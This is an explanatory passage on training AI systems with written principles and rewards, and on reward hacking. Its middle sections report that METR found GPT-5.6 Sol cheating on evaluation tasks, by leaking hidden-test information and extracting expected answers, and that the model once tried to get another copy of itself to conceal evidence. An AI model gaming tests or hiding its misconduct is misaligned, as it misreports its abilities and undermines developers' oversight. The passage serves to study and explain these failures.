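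The principles specify behaviour without a demonstration of each case, so they can apply to requests that nobody foresaw. Besides the principles, people supplied comparisons of how helpful the answers were and a few sample criticisms for the model to imitate. The model had also learned from human text what words such as "harmful" mean.

Later methods give the text a larger role. OpenAI's deliberative alignment (2024) trains a model to recall the relevant parts of a written safety policy and reason about them before it answers. In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its Claude models, which devotes more space to explaining its guidance than to listing rules. Knowing the reasons for the guidance should help a model handle unfamiliar cases, if it interprets those reasons as the writers intended.

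DeepSeek used a simple version of the same idea for R1's general answers. It instructed its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare pairs of answers and prefer those that were helpful, relevant and concise. It then trained a reward model on the resulting 66,000 comparisons. The instructions didn't specify how much extra detail justifies an extra paragraph, so that judgment was left to V3.

DeepSeek also had to guard against biases unrelated to its principles. The order of two answers can affect a model's verdict, so DeepSeek judged each pair four times in random order and kept only the pairs with a clear winner. It also balanced the lengths of the winning and losing answers, because a reward model might otherwise learn just to give longer answers higher scores. Even well-written principles affect the trained model only through these comparisons, and the reward model can pick up any pattern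 in them.

### Reward hacking

Despite these precautions, training for too long on DeepSeek's helpfulness reward led to reward hacking, the exploitation of a faulty reward. The reward kept rising while the model's performance on competitive programming fell. DeepSeek limited the problem by using the helpfulness and safety rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. For the reasoning tasks, it used fixed rules instead of learned reward models. A KL penalty offered little extra protection because DeepSeek replaced the reference policy with the latest model every 400 steps.

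Fixed rules can have loopholes too. A program that checks code by running tests can't distinguish code that solves the problem from code that merely produces the expected outputs. In June 2026 the evaluation organisation METR (2026) found so much cheating of this kind by GPT-5.6 Sol that it couldn't reliably measure the model's abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduced the model as the company's new flagship.

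METR was measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, the length of software task that it can complete half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

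The estimate of the time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The numbers vary so much because they depend on how cheating is counted. Suppose that in ten attempts at very long tasks, a model succeeds honestly three times, cheats four times and fails three times. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the cheating runs are left out and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50 per cent, so these tasks are beyond the horizon on the first method, exactly at it on the second and within it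 on the third. Leaving out the cheating runs also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the first figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR instead used other benchmarks and the general trend to judge that the model's abilities were probably not far beyond those of other leading models. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

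The result doesn't prove that the model learned to cheat from rewards, because METR observed the finished model and didn't examine the rewards used to train it. METR also notes that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Still, if a training environment has similar loopholes and rewards passing tests, reinforcement learning will strengthen any exploit the model finds. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that the model sometimes cheats on tasks.

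Penalising the cheating that people detect may only make cheating harder to detect. METR was reassured that the bad behaviour was fairly obvious and that OpenAI doesn't train against the model's written reasoning, since a model punished for writing about a cheat could learn to cheat without mentioning it. But in some incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR therefore says it might worry more about a future model that appeared to misbehave much less.

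### Do demonstrations avoid the problem?

Pure behaviour cloning gives an agent no score to exploit. If programmers write code that passes the tests without solving the task once in 1,000 tasks, an accurate clone will do so about as often. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each rewarded exploit makes the model more likely to use it again. Honest tutors therefore offer protection against reward hacking. A clone can still fail in other ways, as Chu and colleagues' card player did when it kept counting jacks as 10.

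The protection weakens when a test selects the demonstrations. Suppose a model solves problems honestly in 8 per cent of its attempts and passes the tests by cheating in another 2 per cent. If a program keeps only the attempts that pass, cheating makes up 20 per cent of the examples, up from 2 per cent of all attempts. A model trained to copy these examples learns to cheat because of a flaw in the test, even though it never receives a reward.

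Developers increasingly use demonstrations of this sort. DeepSeek collected 600,000 reasoning examples for Dev3 from successful runs of a model trained on rewards, and also used them to train six smaller models by imitation alone. DeepSeek doesn't report any cheating in these examples, and a mathematics problem with a single numerical answer offers few opportunities for it. With longer programming tasks like METR's, a developer would have to find and remove the cheating runs before another model copied them. A stricter automatic test would help only with the exploits its designers had thought of.
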